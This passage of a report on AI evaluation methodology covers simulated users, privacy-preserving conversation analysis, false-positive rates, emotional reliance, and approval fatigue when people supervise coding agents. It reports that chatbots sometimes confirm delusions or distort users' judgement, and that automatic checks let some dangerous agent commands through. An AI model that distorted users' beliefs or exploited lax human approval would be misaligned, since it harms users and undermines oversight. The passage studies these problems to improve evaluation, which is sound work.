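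The correction removes the simulation's optimistic bias but adds little precision. With 100 people and no simulation, the estimate would be 35%, give or take about 9 points. If the simulated patients failed in different scenarios from the people, the margin on the corrected estimate would widen to about 13 points. Statisticians can prevent this loss of precision by giving the simulation less weight when its results agree poorly with people's. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between simulated and human results, adding 1,000 simulated conversations to 100 participants would then give only about the precision of 130 participants alone. At £2.25 per participant, the provider would have saved less than £70.

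For cheap online studies, then, recruiting more people is simpler. The correction is more useful when participants are expensive, such as specialist nurses, or when evaluators have evidence that a simulation's results closely match human results from one scenario to the next.

Simulation is more useful for deciding what to test. A provider could run 10,000 simulated conversations, select the 50 scenarios with the worst results and recruit people to test those. It should also give people a random sample of the scenarios that simulated users passed, to find what the simulation overlooks. If 60 people tried 60 of those scenarios without a dangerous mistake, the rule of three would put the rate of such mistakes below about 5%, at 95% confidence. That is still a high rate for a medical product, so the provider might want several hundred trials.

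A provider that tunes a simulator on human conversations should hold some of them back for testing. A simulator can learn to copy the people it was tuned on without getting any better at predicting new ones. Holding back whole groups, such as everyone over 70 or every scenario about children, makes the test harder and more relevant.

Calibration can also go out of date when the chatbot changes. Suppose people did 26 points worse than simulated patients with the old version, so the provider subtracts 26 points from the new version's simulated score. If the new version asks eight follow-up questions instead of two, simulated patients will probably answer all eight, but a parent holding a crying child may give up after the third. The simulated score would then rise while the score with real people fell. A change in how the chatbot converses, not just in its knowledge, is therefore a good reason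 to test it with people again.

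## What does observing real use reveal?

Records of real use can show what people ask an AI system to do, how they respond to its answers and roughly how common some risky patterns are. They rarely show what people did afterwards or what they would have done without the system. Rare harms are also hard to count, because even a low rate of labelling errors can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. To find out whether a chatbot makes people lonelier or less skilled, researchers have to follow them over time and, where possible, randomly assign its use.

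### How developers study millions of conversations

A developer's staff cannot read millions of conversations a day, and users who confide in a chatbot would not want them to try. Developers therefore have language models do most of the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, built for this purpose. It works in five main steps:

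1. The developer draws a random sample of conversations.
2. A language model summarises each one, for example by what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
3. A program groups summaries with similar meanings into clusters.
4. The program discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A model writes a description of each remaining cluster, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

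An analyst might then see that many parents ask about fevers, but would not see any parent's message. The method is good at finding uses that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic used it to discover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. The network was not visible in any single conversation.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But recognising that a conversation is about cooking is much easier than judging whether someone has become dependent on a chatbot, and invented conversations may be tidier than real ones.

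The minimum cluster size protects people with unusual conversations, but it also hides rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. With that minimum, a pattern would have to occur in at least 0.05% of a sample of 100,000 conversations to appear. A service with a million conversations a day could therefore have almost 500 dangerous ones of the same kind daily without its analysts seeing a cluster. A larger sample would help, and Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at only $48.81.

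A minimum cluster size doesn't guarantee privacy either. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters when they audited an analysis of 5,000 conversations, but they acknowledge that formal guarantees are hard to apply to written summaries. A minimum also works best when the conversations in a cluster come from unrelated people. An attacker with enough accounts could try to surround one person's conversation with fake ones.

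The rate a developer reports depends on whether it counts conversations or users. Suppose one user in 1,000 has 100 conversations a week about feeling lonely, while the other 999 have five each about other things. Loneliness comes up in about 2% of conversations, but only 0.1% of users talk about it. Both figures are correct, but anyone who confuses them will be off by a factor of about 20.

### When false alarms outnumber real cases

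Developers count a harm they have already defined by giving a language model the definition and having it label each conversation. Suppose in 100 of 100,000 conversations with a health chatbot (0.1%), the user is relying on it instead of seeing a doctor. The labelling model detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Real cases | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
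| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The provider would report a rate of 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate, and only one in 12 flagged conversations would be a real case, even though the model labels 99% of conversations correctly. A model that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time, so overall accuracy is almost useless for judging how well a model detects a rare harm.

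If the provider knows both error rates, it can correct the estimate:

True rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here, that is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), which gives the correct 0.1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the provider estimated that rate at 0.9%, it would get 0.21%, and at 1.1% it would get a negative number. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations.

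Checking the flagged conversations takes less work. If reviewers read 400 of the 1,089 and found 33 real cases, the provider could estimate that about 90 of the flagged conversations were real cases. However, it would need permission to read them, which automatic labelling is partly meant to avoid. Reviewers would also miss the ten real cases that the model did not flag, and they would have to read almost 10,000 unflagged conversations on average to find one.

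Labelling errors can also produce false trends. If a new version of the chatbot writes more warmly and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, the provider will see about 200 more flagged conversations, twice the number of real cases, even though the users have not changed.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

About 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to it, and these signs appear in 0.03% of messages, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The news site Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

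A reported rate limits how high the false-positive rate can be. If OpenAI's system had wrongly flagged 1% of users, it would have reported a rate of at least about 1%, so it must do much better than the model in the example. But a false-positive rate of 0.1% would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI warns of this problem, comparing it to testing for a rare disease, and says that its estimates may change materially. Its announcement does not give the share of flagged users who were real cases. The 0.15% could also be too low, because people can depend on a chatbot for company without writing that they do.

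OpenAI also estimated that a model update had reduced unsuitable replies in such conversations by about 80%. This estimate measures the chatbot's behaviour, so it does not show whether users became less attached.

The most detailed study of emotional use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), combined logs, a survey and a trial. Automatic classifiers labeled more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness or affectionate language. The study compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice-mode users on at least one day. The MIT Media Lab, which worked with OpenAI on the research, reports that the vast majority of conversations contained no emotional cues. Even among heavy users, only a small group had emotional conversations a large share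 of the time, so an average over all users would hide that group.

Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 survey responses, in which heavy users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend. But answering was voluntary, and the survey appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones. The survey may therefore have missed many of the people it was most meant to reach.

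The classifiers are also more likely to flag long conversations by mistake. For the trial, they examined each message or exchange separately and flagged the whole conversation if any one label was positive. With a false-positive rate of 1% per message, a conversation of 50 messages would have about a 39% chance of a false alarm. Heavy users could then look more emotional simply because they write more. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this bias.

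### Conversations in which users hand over judgement

Some users ask a chatbot to decide whether their partner is a bad person, or send their partner messages the chatbot wrote, word for word. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for this behaviour in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, from none to severe. They measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does next.

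| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Moderate or severe cases | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 7,200 | 0.5% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 7,883 | 0.5% |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 13,172 | 0.9% |

These figures cover only the conversations that Sharma and colleagues grouped into clusters, so the full totals may be higher. Severe cases were much rarer. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

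The 0.076% rate is less certain than the sample size suggests. A weaker model first screened out most conversations, leaving 110,233 for a stronger model to rate. If the stronger model wrongly rated just 1% of those as severe, false alarms would account for about 1,100 of the roughly 1,140 conversations behind the reported rate.

Sharma and colleagues compared the stronger model's ratings with human ones on only 50 conversations. They matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. Even if none of the 50 had been wrongly rated severe, the rate of such errors could still be up to about 6%, by the rule of three. The check was therefore too small to confirm the 0.076% figure, though it doesn't show that the figure is wrong. The screening model also missed relevant cases, discarding about 12% of the conversations that the stronger model would have rated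 moderate or severe on at least one measure.

The differences between topics are more convincing because they are large. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with under 1% for software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use, so a provider that looked only at the overall rate would badly underestimate the risk in personal conversations.

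Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users appeared to have acted against their own values, as when someone sent a message written by the chatbot and then wrote "it wasn't me". In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. These rates are probably too low because they count only people who mentioned the outcome in the same conversation. Most people who had acted on a false belief still held it, so they would have had no reason to complain.

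A provider that relied on user ratings could mistake a harmful conversation for a successful one. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. These problems also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

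### Letting agents act without approval

People who over-rely on an AI agent can let it take a harmful action, such as deleting the wrong files, as well as believe a wrong answer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

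Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they may be moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. But the people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, while cautious users gave up earlier. Following the same people over time would help distinguish these explanations. Interruptions are also weak evidence of careful supervision, since 17% of them happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

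Anthropic has less information about agents that other companies build on its models. In a sample of 998,481 actions by such agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to another Claude model's classifications. Anthropic could not link separate actions into sessions or see later checks in a customer's own software.

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off. The 97% approval rate does not measure over-reliance, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

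Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one of the approval requests each tester saw with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could plausibly explain the decline, but people who approve requests quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth request. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Still, an employer could have a complete record of staff approving every action yet still have very little effective oversight.

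The company published these results to support replacing most approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests wear people down, but points out that the check missed 11%. The check became the default for individual and team subscribers in August, so logs will contain fewer human decisions to study. Developers will need to examine which harmful actions the check allows and whether anyone notices them.

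### Does using a chatbot cause loneliness?

Lonely people may use chatbots more because they are lonely. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on loneliness, that 20% of people are lonely, and that 30% of lonely people become heavy users compared with 10% of everyone else. A survey would then find that about 43% of heavy users were lonely, compared with 16% of other people, even though chatbot use had not caused the difference.

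The influence can also run in both directions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the full account of the OpenAI-MIT trial, describes loneliness as both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. Following people over time helps establish which came first, but something else may have caused both. A divorce, for example, could make someone lonelier and also give them more free time to use a chatbot.

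The OpenAI-MIT trial followed 981 people for 28 days. The researchers varied whether participants used text or voice and what they were told to use ChatGPT for, then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Phang and colleagues report that heavier users showed more signs of dependence and had less social contact. People who were lonelier at the start also tended to have worse results.

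Although the trial was randomised, it did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT, so its findings about heavy use are correlations. All participants used some version of ChatGPT, so the trial also could not show whether they would have been less lonely without it.

Voice users had better emotional well-being than text users once the researchers adjusted for time spent. But if voice encourages people to talk for longer, and talking for longer harms them, the adjusted comparison leaves out part of the harm that voice causes. A provider deciding whether to offer voice would also want the unadjusted comparison, because real users would not keep their time constant.

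Drop-out can hide harm in any trial that lasts for weeks. Suppose 100 of 500 chatbot users become lonelier and half of those stop answering questionnaires. If everyone else stays, only 50 of the remaining 450 will report being lonelier, and the rate will appear to be 11% instead of 20%. Researchers should therefore report how many people left each group and try to contact those who left.

A provider could study the effect of heavy use more directly by randomly varying something that changes how much people use its product. OpenAI, for example, has added reminders to take breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. If it showed them to a random half of consenting users and measured everyone's loneliness before the change and six months later, a difference between the two groups would be good evidence that the reminders affected loneliness. But if the reminders barely changed how long people used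 ChatGPT, the study would provide little evidence about heavy use.

### Loss of skill and the AI tutor trials

Logs can show that someone asks for more help each month, but not whether they could still manage alone. To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to test people without AI before and after a period of use, and compare them with people who did not use it. They also have to decide which skills matter. A nurse who could no longer recognise a stroke without software would be worse off, but Sharma and colleagues point out that this is not necessarily true of a person who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars.

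Education offers some of the best evidence, because a tutor is meant to leave the student more capable. Three randomised trials published in 2026 had very different results. In Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, teachers led students in using a Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Stronger students gained the most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and weaker students.

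Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, so the trial measures the effect of making it available more than the effect of learning with it. If one student in ten used a tutor and each gained 0.26 standard deviations, the average gain across all students would be 0.026.

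Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university, with use of the tutor left largely to the students. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. This may be because students used the tutor to finish assignments without learning the material. Logs alone could have made such a tutor look successful, since they would show students asking questions and completing their work.

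The three trials differed in country, age group and product, so they cannot establish that AI tutors work when teachers lead and fail when students are left alone, though their results fit that explanation. A stronger test would give the same tutor to similar classes and randomly choose which teachers lead its use. The trials do show that a single figure for how much AI tutors help would be misleading, and that a specification for testing a tutor should state who decides when students use it.

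### Who can see the evidence?

Providers hold most of the evidence about real use. Academic researchers worked on both the ChatGPT study and the Claude study of judgement, but others cannot simply request the conversations and repeat the analysis. Providers also decide which results to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies face competitive pressure to keep usage data private, even when publishing it would serve the public.

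Researchers outside the companies can study collections of chats that people agreed to make public, but these may not represent ordinary use. When Tamkin and colleagues compared two such collections with Claude's own traffic, one contained many requests for help with image generators, and the other had more conversations in which people tested the limits of a model. Neither would give a good estimate of how many people ask a chatbot about chest pain. People who know that others will read their conversations may also leave out the most personal ones.

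Incident reports and lawsuits can reveal harms that a provider missed or chose not to publish. A court case may disclose months of one person's conversations with an AI. But lawsuits have the same gaps as the incident records discussed earlier, and neither source is likely to include a person who slowly stopped seeing friends.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found many of the same problems across the field. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether a system works as intended, whether the service is dependable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on people.

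Human-AI interaction made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. They list gaps in knowledge about who uses these systems, what users intend and how people and AI systems change each other's behaviour. Asking users directly does not easily fill those gaps. One workshop participant warned that people will ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only if they are unhappy.

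Rao and colleagues also found no settled way to share information about incidents. Existing databases use different criteria, participants were unsure where to report problems, and some thought that incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage. Some harms may not appear as incidents because they are spread across thousands of people and are too small to notice in any one of them. If a chatbot made each user 2% less likely to phone a friend, no user could report it, but a large randomised trial might detect it.

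NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats several of these problems as unsolved. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman ask how researchers can reproducibly measure the changes AI causes in people's lives over time, and the effect of a safeguard on those outcomes. They also ask how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. A provider could begin to answer the last question by publishing its predictions before release and comparing them with what it later observes, as long as it measures the same outcome both times.

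Providers could widen access by letting outsiders analyse data without receiving a copy. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to study such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose (NIST, *Announcement*, 2026). A university team could, for example, submit its own definition of emotional dependence, have the provider run it on a random sample and receive only the totals. The provider would still have to agree, and someone would have to check a sample of the labels against the conversations. The totals would reflect only what users typed, so the team would need to contact consenting users to find out what happened to them.

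## What result should count as acceptable?

A test can show that 6% of a chatbot's users make a dangerous mistake, but deciding whether 6% is too many requires a criterion for acceptable risk. The same result can pass one reasonable criterion and fail another. The decision also depends on how many people took part, whether some groups did much worse than the average, and whether the system has changed since the test.

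The draft European standard prEN 18228 leaves acceptable levels of risk to the provider. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so one limit cannot sensibly cover a wasted phone call and an untreated stroke. CEN-CENELEC also separate the criteria for each remaining risk from those for the overall remaining risk, because small risks add up. If a chatbot had 20 independent hazards that each affected 0.5% of users, about 9.5% would encounter at least one.

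Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before measurement begins. A provider that chose criteria after seeing its results could pick whichever ones its product passes.

### Four criteria, one result

Suppose a health service runs a trial of its chatbot with 2,000 people. Half of them act out an urgent problem and half a minor one. In each half, 500 people use the chatbot and 500 use whatever they normally would.

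Among people who doctors had agreed needed care at once, 30 chatbot users (6%) decide to wait, compared with 40 people (8%) in the control group. Among people with a minor problem, 20% of chatbot users decide to go to hospital needlessly, compared with 12% of the control group.

| Criterion | What the health service requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Dangerous delays in no more than 5% of urgent cases | Fail: the rate is 6% |
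| No worse than the alternative | At most 2 percentage points more delays than with people's usual sources | Pass: the rate is 2 points lower |
| As low as reasonably practicable | No affordable change would reduce delays further | Fail: asking one more question costs almost nothing and cut delays to 4% in a pilot |
| Benefit weighed against risk | At most 100 needless hospital visits for each dangerous delay prevented | Pass: there are 76 |

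The figure of 76 depends on how common urgent problems are in real use. If 5% of users have one, then among 10,000 users the chatbot prevents 10 dangerous delays (2% of 500) and causes 760 needless visits (8% of 9,500). The same chatbot would fail in a service that tolerates only 50 needless visits per delay prevented, as one with crowded emergency departments might, because crowding delays other patients' care.

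A fixed limit is the easiest criterion to check, and it lets buyers compare products. But in this example it would keep the chatbot off the market and leave people with sources that do worse. A regulator also has to decide whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the highest plausible true rate. If 2 of 50 people make a dangerous mistake, the measured rate is 4%, but the true rate could be as high as about 14%. A provider that measured 4% would need at least 1,500 participants to show that the true rate was below 5%.

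Comparing a system with other available resources, including tools that do not use AI, avoids blocking a system that improves on them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that AI companies support, recommends this approach, which it calls "marginal risk", particularly for large-scale threats such as biological weapons.

The result depends on which alternative the evaluator compares the chatbot with. If people who phone a nurse delay getting care in only 3% of urgent cases, chatbot users delay twice as often, though still less often than people who search the web. Both comparisons matter if some users would otherwise have called the nurse.

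This criterion also needs a margin, because no trial can show that two rates are exactly equal. In the example, the plausible range runs from about 5 points fewer delays with the chatbot to 1 point more. That passes with a margin of 2 points, but a stricter regulator could set a smaller one that it would fail. Margins can accumulate. If each new chatbot may be 1 point worse than the last, the fifth could be 5 points worse than the original alternative.

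FDA combines the other two criteria when it reviews medical devices. If serious use errors still occur in the final test, FDA expects the company to show both that it cannot practicably reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A company that could fix a dangerous design flaw cannot put off the fix until the next version.

In one of FDA's examples, users of a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and know the risk, but say "that's just not how I do it". FDA considers the remaining risk acceptable because changing the design would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk.

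The health chatbot would fail FDA's combined test until the service added the extra question, which seems right. The benefit test alone would let the service skip an easy improvement, and a very dangerous product could pass the practicability test if nobody knew how to fix it. But people can disagree about what is practicable and how to weigh a needless visit against a delay. Patients should have a say in that weighting because they bear the risks, while the provider gains from a lenient one.

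### What 15 participants can show

Medical-device companies often test a finished design with only 15 people from each group of users. If every participant has the same chance *p* of making an error, the chance that at least one of *n* participants makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of people who make the error | 15 participants | 60 participants | 300 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
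| 1% | 14% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 6% | 26% |

A test with 15 people will probably reveal an error that one user in ten makes, but it will probably miss an error that one in a hundred makes. Even if none of the 15 makes an error, the true error rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

FDA calls 15 participants a "practical minimum" but says some devices may need more. It bases the number on a 2003 study by Faulkner, who observed 60 people using software and then drew smaller samples from the results. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. Samples of five averaged 86%, but the worst found only 55%. These percentages cover only known problems, and even a study of 60 people has a 55% chance of missing an error that 1% of users make.

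FDA does not offer a formula for sample size because any formula would have to assume that each problem has a known probability and that all users are equally likely to encounter it, and neither is true in practice. The agency treats the test as mainly qualitative. Evaluators watch for errors and "close calls", in which someone nearly causes harm but recovers, and then interview participants to find the cause. FDA does not expect them to estimate how common an error is or compare that rate with a numerical limit.

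A test with 15 people is therefore more useful than it appears from the table. If one of the 15 misses a chatbot's warning because it appears below the edge of the screen, the provider should move the warning, whether the true rate is 2% or 20%. But the provider cannot use this result to advertise that 93% of users notice the warning, or to claim that it has met a 5% limit.

These sample sizes are still current. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) is the August revision of its 2016 guidance. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the agency lists three changes, which revise definitions, revise documentation and delete a report outline, and none concerns sample size. The trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2019) reports that IEC's companion guide on usability also suggests 15 people per group for final tests and five to eight for earlier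 ones.

Testing a chatbot probably requires more participants than testing an injector, because 15 people talking to a chatbot will have 15 different conversations, and a misleading reply might appear in only one of them.

### Rare and severe harms

A harm can be rare because the situation is rare or because few people make the mistake. A small test can deal with rare situations because evaluators can give the same scenario to every participant. FDA recommends including unusual scenarios if an error in them could cause serious harm. Perhaps only one conversation in 10,000 concerns a child with meningitis, but all 15 participants can act out that conversation. If the error rate is about 10%, the provider can expect the error in roughly one of every 100,000 conversations.

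Staging the scenario does not help if only one parent in 1,000 would make the mistake, because finding such errors through user tests alone would take thousands of participants. The provider needs other evidence, such as hazard analysis, automated tests of many wordings, and records of use after release. It can also add a safeguard that works even when the user makes the mistake. For example, a nurse could phone everyone who mentions certain danger signs, and the provider could test whether the software reliably alerts the nurse.

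High severity should also affect the burden of proof. A provider can reasonably release a film recommender and correct bad recommendations later, but if a product could miss a case of meningitis, the provider should have positive evidence of safety first. Finding no errors among 15 people is not enough, because that would probably happen even with an error rate of 1%.

### Averages and user groups

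The 6% rate of dangerous delay in the invented trial could hide a serious problem. Suppose each group has 500 people with an urgent problem, and 50 of them speak limited English.

| | Chatbot | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent speakers | 18 of 450 (4%) | 35 of 450 (8%) |
| Limited English | 12 of 50 (24%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Everyone | 30 of 500 (6%) | 40 of 500 (8%) |

The chatbot halves dangerous delays for fluent speakers but more than doubles them for people with limited English. A provider that reported only the bottom row could truthfully say that its chatbot reduces delays. Under a rule that the chatbot must be no worse than the alternative, it passes on average but appears to fail for people with limited English.

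Fifty people are too few to be sure, since chance alone could occasionally produce a gap as large as the one between 24% and 10%. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 110 people with the chatbot and 110 without it, by the formula given earlier for uplift studies. If only 2% of the public belonged to the group, a random sample would need 5,500 people in each half of the trial to include 110 from the group. It is much cheaper to recruit 220 people from the group directly and give them less weight in the overall average.

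Testing five such groups would take 1,100 people. Paying them at the Oxford trial's rate would cost about £2,500, although recruiting them could cost much more. The number of groups grows quickly if they overlap. Four yes-or-no characteristics produce 16 combinations, so even the medical-device minimum of 15 people per combination would require 240 people.

Providers therefore have to decide which groups to test. RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, explains that the FDA counts a user population as distinct if its members' characteristics could affect how they use the device. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), a coalition of more than 240 US organisations, wants tests for bias across legally protected classes, including race, gender, disability and age.

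These approaches can produce different lists. People who have never used a chatbot might need a separate test under FDA's approach, even though the law does not protect them as a class. A test by race could reveal that a chatbot handles some dialects badly, even if its designers had no reason to suspect a problem. A provider should use both approaches, particularly if its product affects access to health care, work or housing.

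Comparing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a chatbot treats 20 groups equally well and the evaluator tests each one separately at the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear to do worse. An unexpected result for one group is therefore a reason to test that group again with new participants. A provider should not use this uncertainty to dismiss the result, especially if the possible harm is severe.

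### When a result expires

NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes evaluation results as "time-bound", because AI systems and their surroundings change. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) offers a way to decide which changes matter. The manufacturer checks whether a change affects the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling and, if so, whether it affects any critical task.

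Two of FDA's examples show the difference. A company that improves the algorithm in software for detecting gut lesions, without changing how doctors use it, only has to submit a short summary. A company that replaces an infusion pump's monochrome display with a colour touchscreen has to submit a new study with users. These categories determine what companies send to FDA, but companies must still decide for themselves what testing the change requires.

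An update to a chatbot's model is often closer to the new touchscreen than to the improved algorithm. The wording of a reply is most of what a user sees, and a new model may write longer answers, ask more questions or sound more certain. Research Collective notes that FDA's revised definition of a user interface also includes "device logic".

In the lesion example, doctors may check the software's results less carefully if it becomes more accurate, so the old study may no longer predict how often they catch its mistakes.

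Users can behave differently as they gain experience with the same product. Someone who has used a health chatbot 50 times may describe symptoms better than a beginner, but may also have stopped reading the warnings. In Anthropic's test of its programming agent, people rejected fewer dangerous commands after many approvals. A provider should therefore test both new and experienced users. The FDA similarly recommends repeated sessions for some frequently used devices. It also advises leaving a gap between training and testing, from an hour to several days, because people forget what they learned.

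The table suggests triggers for retesting the health chatbot. The numbers are illustrative.

| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Any change to the model or its instructions | Fixed prompts and simulated users |
| Replies become much longer, or the chatbot asks more questions | People, on the tasks affected |
| New button, voice mode or memory between sessions | People, on the tasks affected |
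| Launch in another language or for teenagers | People from the new group |
| Share of users who leave after one message rises from 40% to 55% | People, after a review of conversations |
| Serious incident | The scenario involved, and similar ones |
| Twelve months without a test involving people | A sample of the main scenarios, with a new control group |

A control group belongs in the yearly test because the alternative may have improved since the last one.

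A provider should compare each new version with the last version it tested with people. Suppose it instead compares each update only with the previous one and retests when the success rate falls by 2 percentage points. Ten updates that each lower the rate by 1 point could then take it from 90% to 80% without triggering a test.

After a change, FDA allows a company to retest only the parts of use that the change affects instead of repeating the whole study. But it does not accept rewritten instructions or extra training as a fix without evidence that they work. By the same rule, an AI provider that adds "call a doctor if in doubt" after a bad result would have to show that people act on it.

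### What a test report must disclose

A reader cannot tell whether a result has expired without knowing what the evaluators tested. For the invented trial, the report should include:

- the exact version of the chatbot and the dates of the trial;
- the participants, how the evaluators recruited them, and the number from each group;
- the scenarios and the answers that doctors agreed on;
- the criterion for passing, and when the provider set it;
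- the results for each group, with their plausible ranges;
- every serious error, its probable cause and any fix;
- the groups and harms that the evaluators did not test;
- the changes that would make the result invalid.

Much of this follows NIST's outline, under which evaluators should explain what they could not measure, how uncertain and general their findings are, and why they made their choices. Their documentation should also explain how far the results are likely to apply over time. In September 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, asked NIST to add guidance on confidence intervals and to have results published in a form that both people and software can read. A buyer could then check automatically whether a report still matched the current version of a product.

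Evaluators should also report the errors they discount. FDA allows a company to attribute an error to unrealistic test conditions, but warns that a company that does this for many errors may need to repeat the test. If a provider blames eight of ten dangerous delays on the trial's artificial scenarios, the remaining two are weak evidence about its chatbot.

### Should a standard prescribe methods?

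NIST's outline avoids prescribing test methods because the field is changing quickly. People disagreed widely about that choice in five comments sent in September 2025.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby group, supports voluntary, industry-led standards because they leave room for rapid technical change. The concern is reasonable, since a standard written in 2023 might have ignored agents. The best reply is that a standard can specify what a provider has to find out and leave the method open. For example, a requirement to show how often users follow dangerous advice would apply equally to chatbots and agents, and would not go out of date as either changed.

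The Chamber also wants the standard to have adversarial testing at its core, along with continuous monitoring and a common way to classify severity. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, praises NIST for not mandating methods, yet wants adversarial testing to be a core step for high-risk systems, "rather than optional". These business groups therefore accept some prescription, at least for security, but neither asks for tests of over-reliance or honest mistakes to be a core step.

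TechNet also proposes a library of precisely defined metrics, and organisations would choose the ones that suit their product. This would make results easier to compare without forcing every product through the same test. But a provider could choose the metric that makes its product look best, such as overall accuracy in the used-car experiment described earlier. The library would work better if a provider had to report a few metrics for each type of use and could add others.

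Hugging Face supports NIST's flexible approach but asks for accepted thresholds for the validity and reliability of measurements. A standard could, for example, require two annotators to agree on a certain share of cases before a provider relied on their labels. This would stop providers from presenting poor measurements as evidence, though it would not settle how much harm is acceptable. Labels that are reliable enough to compare two versions of a system may be too unreliable to estimate a rare harm, so a standard could link the threshold to the claim a provider makes.

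The Frontier Model Forum argues that advanced general-purpose AI needs separate guidance. An AI tool that looks for pneumonia in X-rays has a narrow range of inputs and well-understood risks, whereas nobody can list everything a general assistant might do. But providers can still test the common uses discussed earlier. The Forum's examples mostly concern biology and cybersecurity, so guidance built around them could overlook ordinary users' mistakes.

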